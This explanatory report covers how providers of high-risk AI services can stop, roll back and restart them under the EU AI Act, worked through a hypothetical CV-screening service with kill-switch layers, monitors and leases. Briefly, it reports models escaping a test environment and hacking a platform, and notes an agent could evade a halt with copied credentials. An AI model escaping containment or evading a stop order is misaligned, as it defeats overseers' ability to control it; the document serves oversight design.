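# Stopping, rolling back and restarting high-risk AI systems that keep learning or run in the cloud

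## The legal duty to stop, and what is different about learning and cloud-served systems

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It prohibits a few practices, leaves most systems largely alone, and places its strictest requirements on the high-risk systems in between. A system can count as high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure.

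People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it. This is an old and fairly well understood problem for factory machines, which have an emergency stop that brings the moving parts to rest. Software is harder to stop when it runs as dozens of copies in several data centres and may have recently learned something new. The order has to reach every copy, and some tasks will be half done when it arrives. The operator then has to find out what went wrong, decide whether an older version is good enough to restore (a rollback), and restart the service without repeating the fault.

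The amended Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's working copy of the Act with the changes marked.

### A CV-screening service

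A hypothetical company sells CV screening to 400 employers. The company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. When somebody applies for a job, the employer's recruiting software sends the CV to the provider's servers and receives a score. It does this through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another and get answers back. The employer never holds a copy of the model, only an address for sending requests and a key that identifies it as a customer.

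The service runs 60 instances, or copies of the system, behind its API. They are spread across three regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Software at the entrance sends each request to an instance with room for it, so two applicants for the same job may well get their scores from different instances. Separate management software, the control plane, starts, configures and stops the instances but does no scoring. At busy times the service scores up to 5 applications a second. If a stop takes ten minutes to complete at that rate, the system scores up to 3,000 more people after somebody has decided to switch it off.

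Each instance runs a version, which is a fixed combination of model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), prompts, settings, filters and supporting data. Recruiters invite or turn down candidates during the day, and every night an update pipeline trains the model further on those decisions and sends the new version to the instances. For some employers, the service also sends rejections and books interviews based on its scores, so a bad score can affect an applicant before any recruiter has looked at it.

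### What Article 14(4)(e) requires

Article 14(4) of the Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to make five things possible for the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Under point (e), they must also be able to intervene while the system is running, or to interrupt it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

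To intervene is to change what a running system does without ending its operation. In the CV service, an overseer intervenes by switching off the automatic rejections while scoring continues. To interrupt is to end the operation, at least temporarily. The sentence joins the two verbs with "or", so a provider might argue that offering one is enough. That reading is risky because some faults have no partial remedy, and a service that overseers can adjust but never halt would be hard to reconcile with the second half of the sentence.

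The legislators put the word "stop" in inverted commas and added "or a similar procedure", so nobody has to fit a physical button. A command in an administration console would do, and the wording might also allow a phone call to an engineer who then runs a script. The procedure has to bring the system to a safe halt, but the text sets no time limit. A slow procedure could therefore meet the wording of point (e) even if the system issued thousands of scores before it stopped. It would fit badly, though, with the second paragraph of the article, which says that oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

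"Safe state" is the hardest part, because the Act uses the term without defining it. Switching a system off is not always safe. In its guide to human oversight, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) uses a smart insulin pump as one of two worked examples and raises the risk of a sensor fault that leads to a wrong dose. Cutting the pump's power would prevent the wrong dose but leave a diabetic patient without insulin. CV screening has milder versions of the same problem. If an employer's software treats a missing score as a zero, switching the service off will reject people. If the service is switched off after it has told a candidate about an interview but before it has added the interview to the recruiter's calendar, the candidate will arrive when the recruiter is not expecting them.

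The paragraph's opening words qualify all five abilities, which overseers get "as appropriate and proportionate". Under the third paragraph, this depends on the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of its use. A provider whose system only makes recommendations could therefore argue that it needs no elaborate stop, since a person can ignore the output, which is the ability in point (d). This is a fair argument for one recruiter with one doubtful score. It is much weaker when hundreds of employers receive scores from the same faulty version, because ignoring them one at a time depends on every recruiter noticing the fault. It fails for employers whose rejections go out automatically, because nobody has a chance to ignore the score. Proportionality therefore seems to require more of the CV service for some customers than for others, even though all of them use the same 60 instances.

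The third paragraph contains a second qualifier. Providers must build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. An employer can carry out some of these alone, for instance by no longer sending CVs. But it cannot access the instances, which run on the provider's servers, or halt the nightly training. How the provider and employer divide the authority to order a stop is therefore as much a practical matter as a legal one.

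### When the duty applies

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. "Stand-alone" here means the uses in the third annex, so the CV service falls under the earlier date. The amendment changed when point (e) starts to apply but not its wording.

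Article 14 does not apply directly to products under one group of EU laws, including those on aircraft and motor vehicles. For the remaining products, the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where the law on that product already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so a maker of AI for medical devices may not know until then exactly which stopping duty it faces. The provider of the CV service already knows that the duty applies and has about a year from December 2026 to work out how to fulfil it.

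### How much guidance there is

The Act has no rule on how a stop works in software with many copies or changing weights. Point (e) refers to "the system" in the singular, and the text does not specify whether that means all 60 instances or only the service as one employer receives it. It also does not specify whether training must stop when scoring does, or which version may return to service afterwards. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, comes closest. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and it requires providers of systems that continue to learn to guard against "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" (feedback loops). Both provisions concern how a provider designs the system, and neither connects learning with the stop.

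Harmonised standards are meant to fill this kind of gap. Once the EU has listed one of these European technical standards in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which conforms to it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standards are badly late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In the opening recitals of the Omnibus, the EU cites the delay as a reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

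The relevant standard is prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. AESIA's guide shows that in December 2025 oversight was still due to share a single document with logging and transparency. By July 2026 it had its own part, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet that lists the work in progress. The German edition of the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry, in which anyone could comment, closed on 7 October. Two weeks later, European Parliament Research reported that one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published and that all the others were under development. As of early December, there is no sign of a final text of prEN 18229-3.

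The draft is sold from about 105 euros, but DIN publishes its contents list for free. Clause 5.7.5 is titled "Safe state transition". It follows clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing output, so the order closely matches points (d) and (e) of the Act. The clause is about a page long at most, since it starts on page 23 and the next main topic starts on page 24. Other headings also relate to stopping, including "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". There is no chapter on cloud services, and no heading mentions continuous learning or systems that run as many instances, though the clauses may still touch on either.

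The final version of prEN 18229-3 could arrive quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies in charge, announced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote that normally follows, and comments are held for the next version of the standard. If prEN 18229-3 takes this route, its first edition will probably be much like the draft, and anything commenters found missing will have to be added in a later edition.

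AESIA describes its guide as a non-binding stopgap until the standards are ready. The guide covers the five abilities of Article 14(4) in about four pages, with interruption last. Its worked examples are the insulin pump and a system that grants public aid. This leaves little room to explain how to stop a system, let alone a service with 60 instances.

### Safe, unsafe and out of control

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, gives a usable definition of "safe state", though it has no formal tie to the AI Act. This technical specification from the two main international standards bodies defines a safe state as one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe. A note to the definition of an unsafe state adds that uncertain states count as unsafe. This has large effects in practice,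 because a system is not in a safe state if the operator does not know what condition it is in.

ISO/IEC single out one group of unsafe states, in which the system is out of control, meaning that it "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The specification lists causes including interrupted communication, a defect in the system, a shortage of resources and security problems. An ordinary program behind a broken network link is out of control in this sense, so the term doesn't imply that the system is resisting control.

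Suppose the provider of the CV service orders a halt, and 57 of the 60 instances confirm that they have stopped, but the other three do not respond. They may have crashed, in which case they do no harm, or a network fault may have cut them off from the control plane while employers' requests still reach them, in which case they are still scoring applications. With work spread evenly at peak load, three instances handle one application every four seconds, or 900 an hour. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the provider has to treat the service as unsafe until it can tell which has happened.

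The same document gives two conditions a system must meet to be controllable. It must be able to show its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that move it from one state to another. The three silent instances do not meet the first condition and may not meet the second. ISO/IEC also advise that each state should mean something to the business, last long enough for someone to test it, be observable (through logs, for example), and be reachable by a defined set of operations. For the CV service, this suggests naming the states in advance, such as "scoring, with no letters or bookings" and "fully halted", each with a written procedure for reaching it and a way to check that every instance has done so.

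ISO/IEC also treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and a separate one that controls it. Cloud services already work this way, with a control plane separate from the instances. The stop is therefore only as dependable as the controlling system.

Conforming to TS 8200 brings no presumption of compliance with the Act, and a court or an authority could interpret "safe state" differently. "Unwanted consequences" is also very broad. For example, a halt on the last day before an application deadline has unwanted consequences for somebody almost whatever the provider does. Still, the definition is public and international, and the rule about uncertain states is cautious. A provider that adopts it is unlikely to have a weaker stop than the Act requires.

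### Three ways a deployed system changes

The specification has a separate clause, less than a page long, on the controllability of continuous learning systems. The AI Act also allows for change after deployment in its definition of an AI system, which "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In practice, a system can change in three different ways, and stopping it means something different for each.

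The most familiar kind of change is the periodic release. Every few weeks or months, the provider's staff release a new version with retrained weights, a rewritten prompt or a stricter filter. That version stays fixed until the next release. If complaints begin the day after a release, the release is the likely cause, and an unaltered copy of the previous version usually still exists. During the minutes or hours it takes the new version to reach every instance, two applicants for the same job may get scores from different versions.

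With continuous learning, data gathered in use changes the weights. Some systems learn after every interaction, while the CV service learns in nightly batches, producing 365 versions a year, most of which nobody will have examined closely. Faults can develop gradually. Suppose the model begins to score applicants with career breaks slightly too low. Recruiters, who mostly open the CVs near the top of the list, invite fewer of them. The pipeline uses those decisions as evidence that such applicants are weak, and the next version scores them lower still. Article 15 addresses this feedback loop. By the time someone notices, there may be no clear date on which the fault began, and last week's version may have a milder form of it. Halting the 60 instances would not end the process either. If the pipeline keeps running on decisions that recruiters made after seeing the faulty scores, the version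 due to go into service the next morning will be worse than the one that was stopped. It is hard to call that a halt in a safe state, even though no instance is answering requests. The drift may also amount to a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment under the Act.

Persistent memory is easier to overlook because the weights do not change. The system stores notes, user profiles or indexed documents outside the model and reads them when handling later requests. Suppose the CV service kept notes on each employer's preferences and once wrongly recorded that a certain hospital does not accept foreign nursing diplomas. It would then mark down foreign-trained nurses for that hospital only. The version number would be the same for all 400 employers, and testing the model on its own would reveal nothing wrong. Restarting the instances or restoring last month's weights would not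 help, because the note is in a database and the system would read it again.

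## Deciding who can stop what, and on what signs

Whoever orders a stop has to decide how much to stop, which depends partly on what is wrong and partly on which controls they have. The wrong note about nursing diplomas affects one hospital, so switching off the system for the other 399 employers would protect nobody. The gradual fault over career breaks affects all 400, so switching off the system for any one of them would hardly reduce its effect.

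### From one score to the whole service

For the CV service, the possible scopes run from a single score to everything behind the API.

| What stops | Who holds the control | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One output, such as a score | The recruiter who receives it | The recruiter, who has to read the CV |
| One task, such as scoring an applicant and booking an interview | The employer's overseer, if the provider has built a cancel command; otherwise the provider | The applicant, who waits |
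| One employer's access | The employer, by sending no more CVs; the provider, by blocking the employer's key | That employer and its applicants |
| One version | The provider | Every employer whose requests go to that version |
| One region | The provider | All employers, if the other regions slow down under the extra load |
| The whole service | The provider | All 400 employers, their applicants and the provider |

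Stopping a region helps when something is wrong with the data centres there, such as a failing network. It does little against a bad version, because the software at the entrance would send that region's requests to the other two regions, where the same version would score them. The version itself has to be stopped, but once the nightly update has reached all 60 instances, that means stopping the service unless an older version takes over.

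The provider can also stop one function for everybody, most obviously the automatic rejections, and leave the rest running. AESIA advises against automation of this kind, in which a high-risk system acts first and a person can only reverse the action later.

A provider that halts its service loses income and may owe its customers compensation. If it waits, the harm falls on wrongly rejected applicants, who are not its customers and will probably never find out about the error. The provider therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence than it should. The best remedy is probably to write down beforehand which signs lead to which stop, and who may order it. Article 17 of the AI Act already requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. That framework would be a good place to record that the engineer on duty at night can halt the service without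 asking a director.

### What the law asks of each party

Before the system goes on the market, the provider has to decide on the oversight measures under Article 14(3), whether built in or left to the deployer, and describe them in the instructions for use. The "stop" button is for the deployer's own overseers. In a shared service, the more workable reading is that each employer gets a built-in control over its own access, since a recruiter at one employer can hardly be meant to halt scoring for the other 399. Under this reading, the provider keeps the wider controls and has somebody on duty to use them.

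Article 26(5) requires a deployer, such as an employer, to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that the system, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform, without undue delay, the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The word "may" means the employer doesn't need proof of a risk, but the Act doesn't specify a percentage or number of complaints that triggers the duty. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a short explainer from a German engineering association, describes the trigger as "if risks or malfunction arise". This is broader than the article, under which a malfunction that poses no such risk doesn't create the duty.

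Under Article 20, a provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The definitions of withdrawal and recall, which Osborne Clarke reproduce with the rest of the amended text, fit goods in shops better than an API. Withdrawal is meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For the CV service this would most naturally mean ending new sales, and the 400 existing customers might stay connected. Recall covers returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. No employer has a copy to return, so in practice the provider would block every customer's key or halt the instances, which is hard to distinguish from disabling the system. An emergency notice that the provider is "withdrawing" the system may therefore leave existing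 use unaffected, so the notice should state which requests will fail and from when.

A system can also comply with the Act and still be dangerous. If the provider learns of such a risk, Article 20 requires it to investigate at once and inform the authorities, but does not expressly require a halt. Article 82 partly fills this gap by letting an authority demand that the risk be removed from a compliant system.

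Authorities have wide powers but work slowly. Under Article 79, an authority that suspects a risk evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from its national market. Three weeks is a long time for a service that can score 3,000 people in ten minutes, and the authority cannot switch the system off itself. Its powers reach further than any employer's, though, because the operator has to correct the system everywhere in the EU.

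Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office now has sole charge, with some exceptions, of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (a model suited to many tasks, such as a large language model). Its authority generally covers the provider but not the provider's customers. An employer using such a system would still answer to its national authority, so the employer and the provider could be dealing with different authorities.

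### Who can see the fault

An employer often has too little information to know that it should stop using the system. The service handles 18,000 applications an hour, an average of 45 for each of the 400 employers. A fault that wrongly rejects 3% of applicants would affect 540 people an hour across the service but only one or two at each employer, mixed in with correct rejections. The provider has all 18,000 scores, but it does not know which applicants would have been good at the job, and it may never learn of complaints made to employers.

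The same difficulty affects companies that supply general-purpose AI through an API. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, Schnurr (2026) argues that even a supplier with few customers may see little of how they use its system. Schnurr also finds that the Act contains little on how companies along the chain should tell one another about modifications. Employers must report a risk under Article 26(5), but each judges the risk from its own 45 applications an hour.

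A provider can close part of this gap by collecting weaker signals. It could give recruiters a button to report scores that look wrong, and require somebody on its own staff to investigate when, say, five employers report the same pattern in a day. It already collects recruiters' decisions for training, so it could also count how often they overrule the score and for which applicants. That count would miss the automatic rejections, which no recruiter looks at, so somebody would have to read a random sample of those CVs.

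How much of a service to stop also depends on where the problem began. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. If an employer's settings are at fault, cutting off that employer is enough, and halting the whole service would be a mistake.

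The decision is harder in a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and a separate ward system uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. Suppose the rating system's vendor updates it on newer patient data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system's vendor validated it on the old ratings, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Ward staff would see bad alarms and stop the ward system, while the rating system's vendor would see only improved accuracy. Stopping the rating system instead would remove an input needed by both the ward system and a third system that advises on anaesthetic doses. The hospital is best placed to see the whole chain, so it needs a list of which systems feed which before it decides what to switch off.

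### When another company controls the model

A provider may not control everything behind its API. The CV service, for example, might first send each CV to another company's language model, which turns it into a list of jobs, dates and qualifications. That company could then change the model in a way that alters how the list shows gaps between jobs, or switch it off and leave 60 working instances with nothing to score. In a variant of Schnurr's hiring example, the vendor moves to a newer general-purpose model, and the accuracy of the screening changes significantly. If the vendor always calls the latest model, its supplier could cause the same change without the vendor doing anything.

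Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the supplies this rule covers. While the changes were still provisional, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that they would extend cooperation duties to makers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

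The article leaves the two companies to work out what happens in an emergency. To prepare for a stop, the contract should require notice to the provider before the model changes or is withdrawn, and should keep a fixed version available for a stated period. The provider also needs to be able to see which version answered each request, and to have an emergency phone contact at night. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, and it would be sensible to include these provisions.

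Some providers will struggle to get such a contract. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes companies that reach a model through a cloud host and have a contract with the host, but perhaps none with the model's maker. A system may also call an outside web service, such as a search engine, while it is running. Schnurr thinks a written agreement would be particularly hard to obtain in this case, since the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service.

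Governments could also take a model away for reasons unrelated to hiring. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several US bills. One of them, the AI Kill Switch Act introduced in late July, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down AI systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. If such a law were used against an American model, a European CV-screening company that relies on the model could lose it with little warning.

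Article 17 includes security of supply in the provider's quality management, so the provider has to plan for losing access to a supplier's model. The obvious precaution is a spare model from a second supplier, but it will give different results for some CVs. The provider therefore needs to test it with the rest of the system before it is needed.

### What happens to the next CV

AESIA calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately and a business continuity plan to restore the process it supports. For the CV service, that means deciding in advance what to do with applications that arrive while the system is off.

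The simplest choice is to refuse requests with an explicit error message. This works even when almost everything else has broken, and it prevents the system from releasing faulty scores. But refusal is harmful if people need an answer by a certain time and have no other way to get one. For example, a family that applies to the public aid system in AESIA's guide gets no money if it receives no answer. The harm is milder for job applicants on the night a vacancy closes, but worse if the employer's software treats a missing score as zero.

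Queueing the applications for people to review keeps them under consideration but takes labour. At two minutes per CV, 45 applications an hour need 90 minutes of reading, so the average employer would need one and a half full-time recruiters for the task. Most employers could manage that for an afternoon, but few could keep it up for a month. The queue should also hide the suspect scores, because recruiters who can see them may rely on them.

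A simple fixed rule can reduce the load, for example by passing on everybody who holds the licence that the job requires. Such a rule is easy to test and behaves the same way on every instance. But a rule that requires five unbroken years of experience would penalise career breaks much as the drifting model did. Using the rule only to move people forward, and leaving the rest for a recruiter, removes most of that danger. The provider should include the rule in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, because a change already covered there does not count as a substantial modification.

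Returning to an older version disrupts employers least, as long as that version does not have the fault. It would not help with a wrong note in a database or a change in the supplier's model.

### Acting before anyone is sure

The first signs of a fault are usually ambiguous. Suppose the provider's staff think there is a 20% chance that the fault is real. If it is, it wrongly rejects 3% of applicants, and 18,000 applications are arriving every hour. Waiting then costs, on average:

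0.20 × 0.03 × 18,000 = 108 wrongful rejections per hour

The rule is to halt when the expected harm of waiting exceeds the harm the halt would do in the same time. The true number of wrongful rejections is either 540 or zero, and the average, weighted by the probability of each, is 108, or 0.6% of the 18,000 applicants. If a missed chance is as bad as a wrongful rejection, a halt that prevents all the wrongful rejections is worthwhile unless it deprives more than 0.6% of applicants of a chance at a job. This threshold is the same on a quiet day, though waiting then harms fewer people.

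The length of the investigation matters less than one might expect, because a longer one increases both the harm from halting the system and the harm from leaving it running. But it matters a great deal if the harm from halting suddenly jumps, for instance at midnight when vacancies close.

The provider can also choose a milder measure than a full halt. Suppose that holding automatic rejections for a recruiter to review prevents two thirds of the wrongful ones, because some recruiters will still follow the bad score, and that 5 applicants an hour lose their chance through the delay. Queueing everything with the scores hidden prevents all the wrongful rejections, but 45 applicants an hour lose their chance. Refusing requests also prevents them all, but 270 do. These figures are invented, but a provider could estimate its own in a drill. The table gives the expected number of people harmed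 per hour.

| Measure | 1% chance the fault is real | 8% | 20% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 5 | 43 | 108 | 486 |
| Hold automatic rejections | 7 | 19 | 41 | 167 |
| Queue everything for people | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Refuse requests | 270 | 270 | 270 | 270 |

On these assumptions, holding the rejections is the best choice whenever the chance of a real fault is between about 1.4% and 22%. That range is reassuring, because the 20% is a guess and probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Refusing requests at that level of doubt would do more harm than carrying on.

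Counting the people affected does not capture how serious each harm is. If the fault mostly rejects women returning from parental leave, a wrongful rejection is discrimination, and many people would consider it worse than an application delayed too long in a queue. The provider can give wrongful rejections more weight, which favours stopping sooner. Whatever the calculation shows, Article 26(5) requires an employer with reason to consider that there may be a risk to suspend use. It makes no exception for expensive halts, so the calculation can only help the employer choose what to do in the meantime.

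### Automatic triggers and false alarms

With 108 wrongful rejections expected every hour, a delay in finding the right person to make the decision can do harm. A monitor can act within seconds, but most of its alarms may be false even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose it checks every hour, or 8,760 times a year, whether the rejection rate for some group has jumped. Nine of those checks coincide with a new fault, and the monitor detects about eight. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, or about 88 times a year. About 8 of its 96 alarms, or 8%, are therefore real.

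If every alarm sent all applications to people for an hour, 4,320 applicants would lose their chance over the year's 96 alarms, assuming every hour was busy. The eight real alarms would save 540 applicants each, also 4,320 in total, so the trigger would achieve nothing overall. If each alarm held only the automatic rejections, 480 applicants would lose their chance and 2,880 would be saved. The monitor should therefore hold the rejections without human approval and call a person to decide on anything wider.

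If a second monitor is just as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, alarms from both in the same hour raise the chance of a real fault to about 89%, and queueing everything becomes the better choice. Such independence is hard to get. If both monitors track rejection rates, both may go off when thousands of new graduates apply in the same week, even if the system has no fault. Complaints from employers or a daily test on a fixed set of CVs would make a better second sign. The daily test can also catch gradual drift, which a monitor that compares each hour with the one before may miss completely.

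Staff who get eighty-eight false alarms a year, more than one a week, may begin to dismiss them. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. A provider could use the same idea to check whether people still respond to alarms. AESIA would confine the mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in the live service could lead to a real one.

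## Halting every running instance

Suppose two independent monitors have gone off and the engineer on duty orders a halt to the CV service. The time to halt runs from that order until the last instance stops producing effects, meaning anything that reaches someone outside the service, such as a score, a rejection letter or a calendar entry. An instance that has finished scoring but still has a letter waiting to go out hasn't halted.

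The number of people exposed is at most the time to halt multiplied by the rate at which the system processes people. If a service takes 90 seconds to stop at its peak rate of 5 applications a second, it scores up to 450 more people after the order to stop. The actual number will usually be lower because most instances stop before the last one does.

The time before a stop order often matters more than the time taken to carry it out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) describes the monitoring rules OpenAI adopted afterwards. Its tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation at once. These rules cover OpenAI's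 internal work, not the models it serves to customers. In the CV service, an hour of alerting and checking would expose 18,000 applicants, 40 times as many as a 90-second stop would. Cutting the stop from 90 seconds to 60 would spare 150 people, while deciding five minutes earlier would spare 1,500. A fast stop makes the most difference when a monitor triggers it, because nobody has to decide first.

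### Where a stop can act

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that a stop can act at many levels, from the chips up to the network. Each level has an owner who has technical control over it and may not be the system's developer. Measures at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them.

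Five levels matter for the CV service. The speeds below are rough estimates for a cloud service of this kind.

| Where the stop acts | Speed | Reach | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway refuses new requests | Seconds to a minute | Every request that arrives from outside | Requests and batches already inside; the nightly training |
| Provider revokes credentials | Seconds, or up to an hour or so for tokens that stay valid until they expire | The models, mail accounts and calendars that the credentials open | The instances, including any scoring that needs no credential |
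| Configuration flag switches off a version or function | Seconds to a minute | Every instance that reads the flag | Hung instances, those with old settings, and other versions |
| Control plane terminates instances | Half a minute to several minutes | Every instance the control plane can find and contact | Letters and bookings already in other systems; the software that starts replacements |
| Somebody cuts the network or power | Seconds, once the right person acts | Everything on that network or power supply | Other regions; with a network cut, work inside the isolated machines |

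A good first step is to refuse new requests at the gateway, the software at the service's entrance, because this works however badly the instances behave. The change can also take effect quickly. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries web traffic for many other companies, reported that one settings change reached its whole network about a minute after deployment. But if an employer has just uploaded 2,000 CVs in one batch, those CVs are already past the gateway, and the instances will keep processing them unless something else stops the work.

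Closing the gateway first also makes the other measures more effective. On a quiet night the 60 instances have plenty of spare capacity. If the control plane terminates half of them while the gateway is open, the gateway sends their requests to the other half, and the number of scores may not fall.

Credentials are the keys and passwords that an instance uses to reach other systems. Revoking its email and calendar credentials stops letters and bookings but not scoring. Revoking its credential for the model may achieve little, because an instance that already has the weights in memory can keep scoring until it restarts. If the instance scores by calling another company's model over an API, blocking the API key does stop the scoring. How quickly revocation works depends on how the other system checks credentials. Some systems look up each credential in a central list, so revocation takes effect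 within seconds. Many accept a signed token until it expires, often after an hour, without checking a list. A provider that wants a quick stop should therefore issue tokens that last minutes.

One commercial product, "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, already works this way. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that it lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) or a company's whole account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the product manages, but a password the agent had copied from elsewhere would presumably still work.

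A configuration flag is a setting that each instance reads before it acts. It is the most precise of the five, since it can switch off version 212 and leave version 211 running, or switch off only the automatic rejections. The instance also stays up with its model in memory, so staff can examine it. But the flag relies on the instance's own code, which may be faulty. A flag that names one version also doesn't stop the next, so the nightly update could install version 213 and restart the service.

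Terminating an instance ends the program even if the program doesn't respond. The control plane normally signals each instance to finish, waits, and then forces any still running to end. The default wait is 30 seconds in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. Messages already in the mail server's queue still go out, and some multi-step tasks stop partway through.

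Cutting the network or power has drawbacks, though it sounds like the surest method. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. A provider that rents its machines cannot unplug a cable, but it can close its virtual network or delete the machines. Cutting the network prevents staff from seeing what the instances are doing, and under the ISO/IEC definition an uncertain state counts as unsafe. An isolated instance may also finish the work it has stored and send the results when the connection returns. Cutting the power prevents that but can leave half-written records, so it makes sense as a last resort.

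### Why stopped instances come back

The cloud control plane stores a target number of instances, here 60, and starts a new one whenever the count falls below it. If somebody terminates all 60 without changing the target, 60 new copies of the same faulty version may be running within minutes.

Automatic scaling can make this worse. It raises the target number of instances when requests pile up, and they pile up during a half-finished stop because fewer instances are left to handle them. The service could end up with more instances than it had before the stop.

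Health checks can also restart an instance that was meant to stay stopped. The control plane sends every instance a test request every few seconds and restarts any that don't answer properly. An instance that responds to a stop flag by refusing all requests may fail this test and be restarted. If it then begins work before reading the flag, it will start scoring again. The usual remedy is to use separate signals for "alive" and "ready for work", so that a stopped instance can report that it is alive but not ready.

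Other tools can undo a stop. Some deployment software compares the live settings with a stored file every few minutes and resets any that differ, including those an engineer changed by hand in an emergency. Failover software may start extra instances in one region when another stops responding.

To stop a service completely, a provider therefore has to change the instructions for running it as well as shut down the running instances. The CV provider has to set both the target and the minimum number of instances to zero in all three regions. It also has to suspend scaling, the deployment tool and the nightly update, and block the faulty version from loading. The best protection against anything the provider has forgotten is to make every new instance start in a stopped state and score nothing until it receives permission.

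### Orders and leases

Sending a stop order to each of 60 instances is fast, but any instance that doesn't receive the order keeps running. Resending it helps if the network dropped the message, but not if a fault has cut the instance off from the control plane while applications can still reach it.

A lease is a short permission to run that expires unless the control plane renews it, so an instance that receives no renewal stops by default. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a hardware version in which every data-centre chip would need a message each minute to keep operating.

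Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds and each instance renews it every 10. To stop the service, the control plane refuses all further renewals. In the worst case it renewed one instance's lease an instant before the order, so that instance has the full 30 seconds left. The instance's clock may be up to 1 second behind the control plane's, which lets it accept work for 31 seconds. It may accept one more application just before the lease runs out, and the longest application takes 20 seconds. Therefore:

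time to halt ≤ lease term + clock error + longest request = 30 + 1 + 20 = 51 seconds

At peak load that exposes at most 255 applicants.

The bound holds only if the provider enforces each part of it. The provider has to monitor the clocks, and the service has to cut off any request that runs past 20 seconds, because one that hangs for ten minutes would extend the time to halt by almost as long. The lease should also state a fixed expiry time. If it instead ran for 30 seconds from arrival, a 15-second network delay would add 15 seconds to the bound.

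A simple extra check removes the 20 seconds from the bound, lowering it to about 31 seconds. Each instance checks its lease again just before releasing a score and discards the score if the lease has expired. A machine that freezes between the check and the release, as virtual machines occasionally do, could still release a score late, but the gateway can catch this by refusing any score whose lease has expired.

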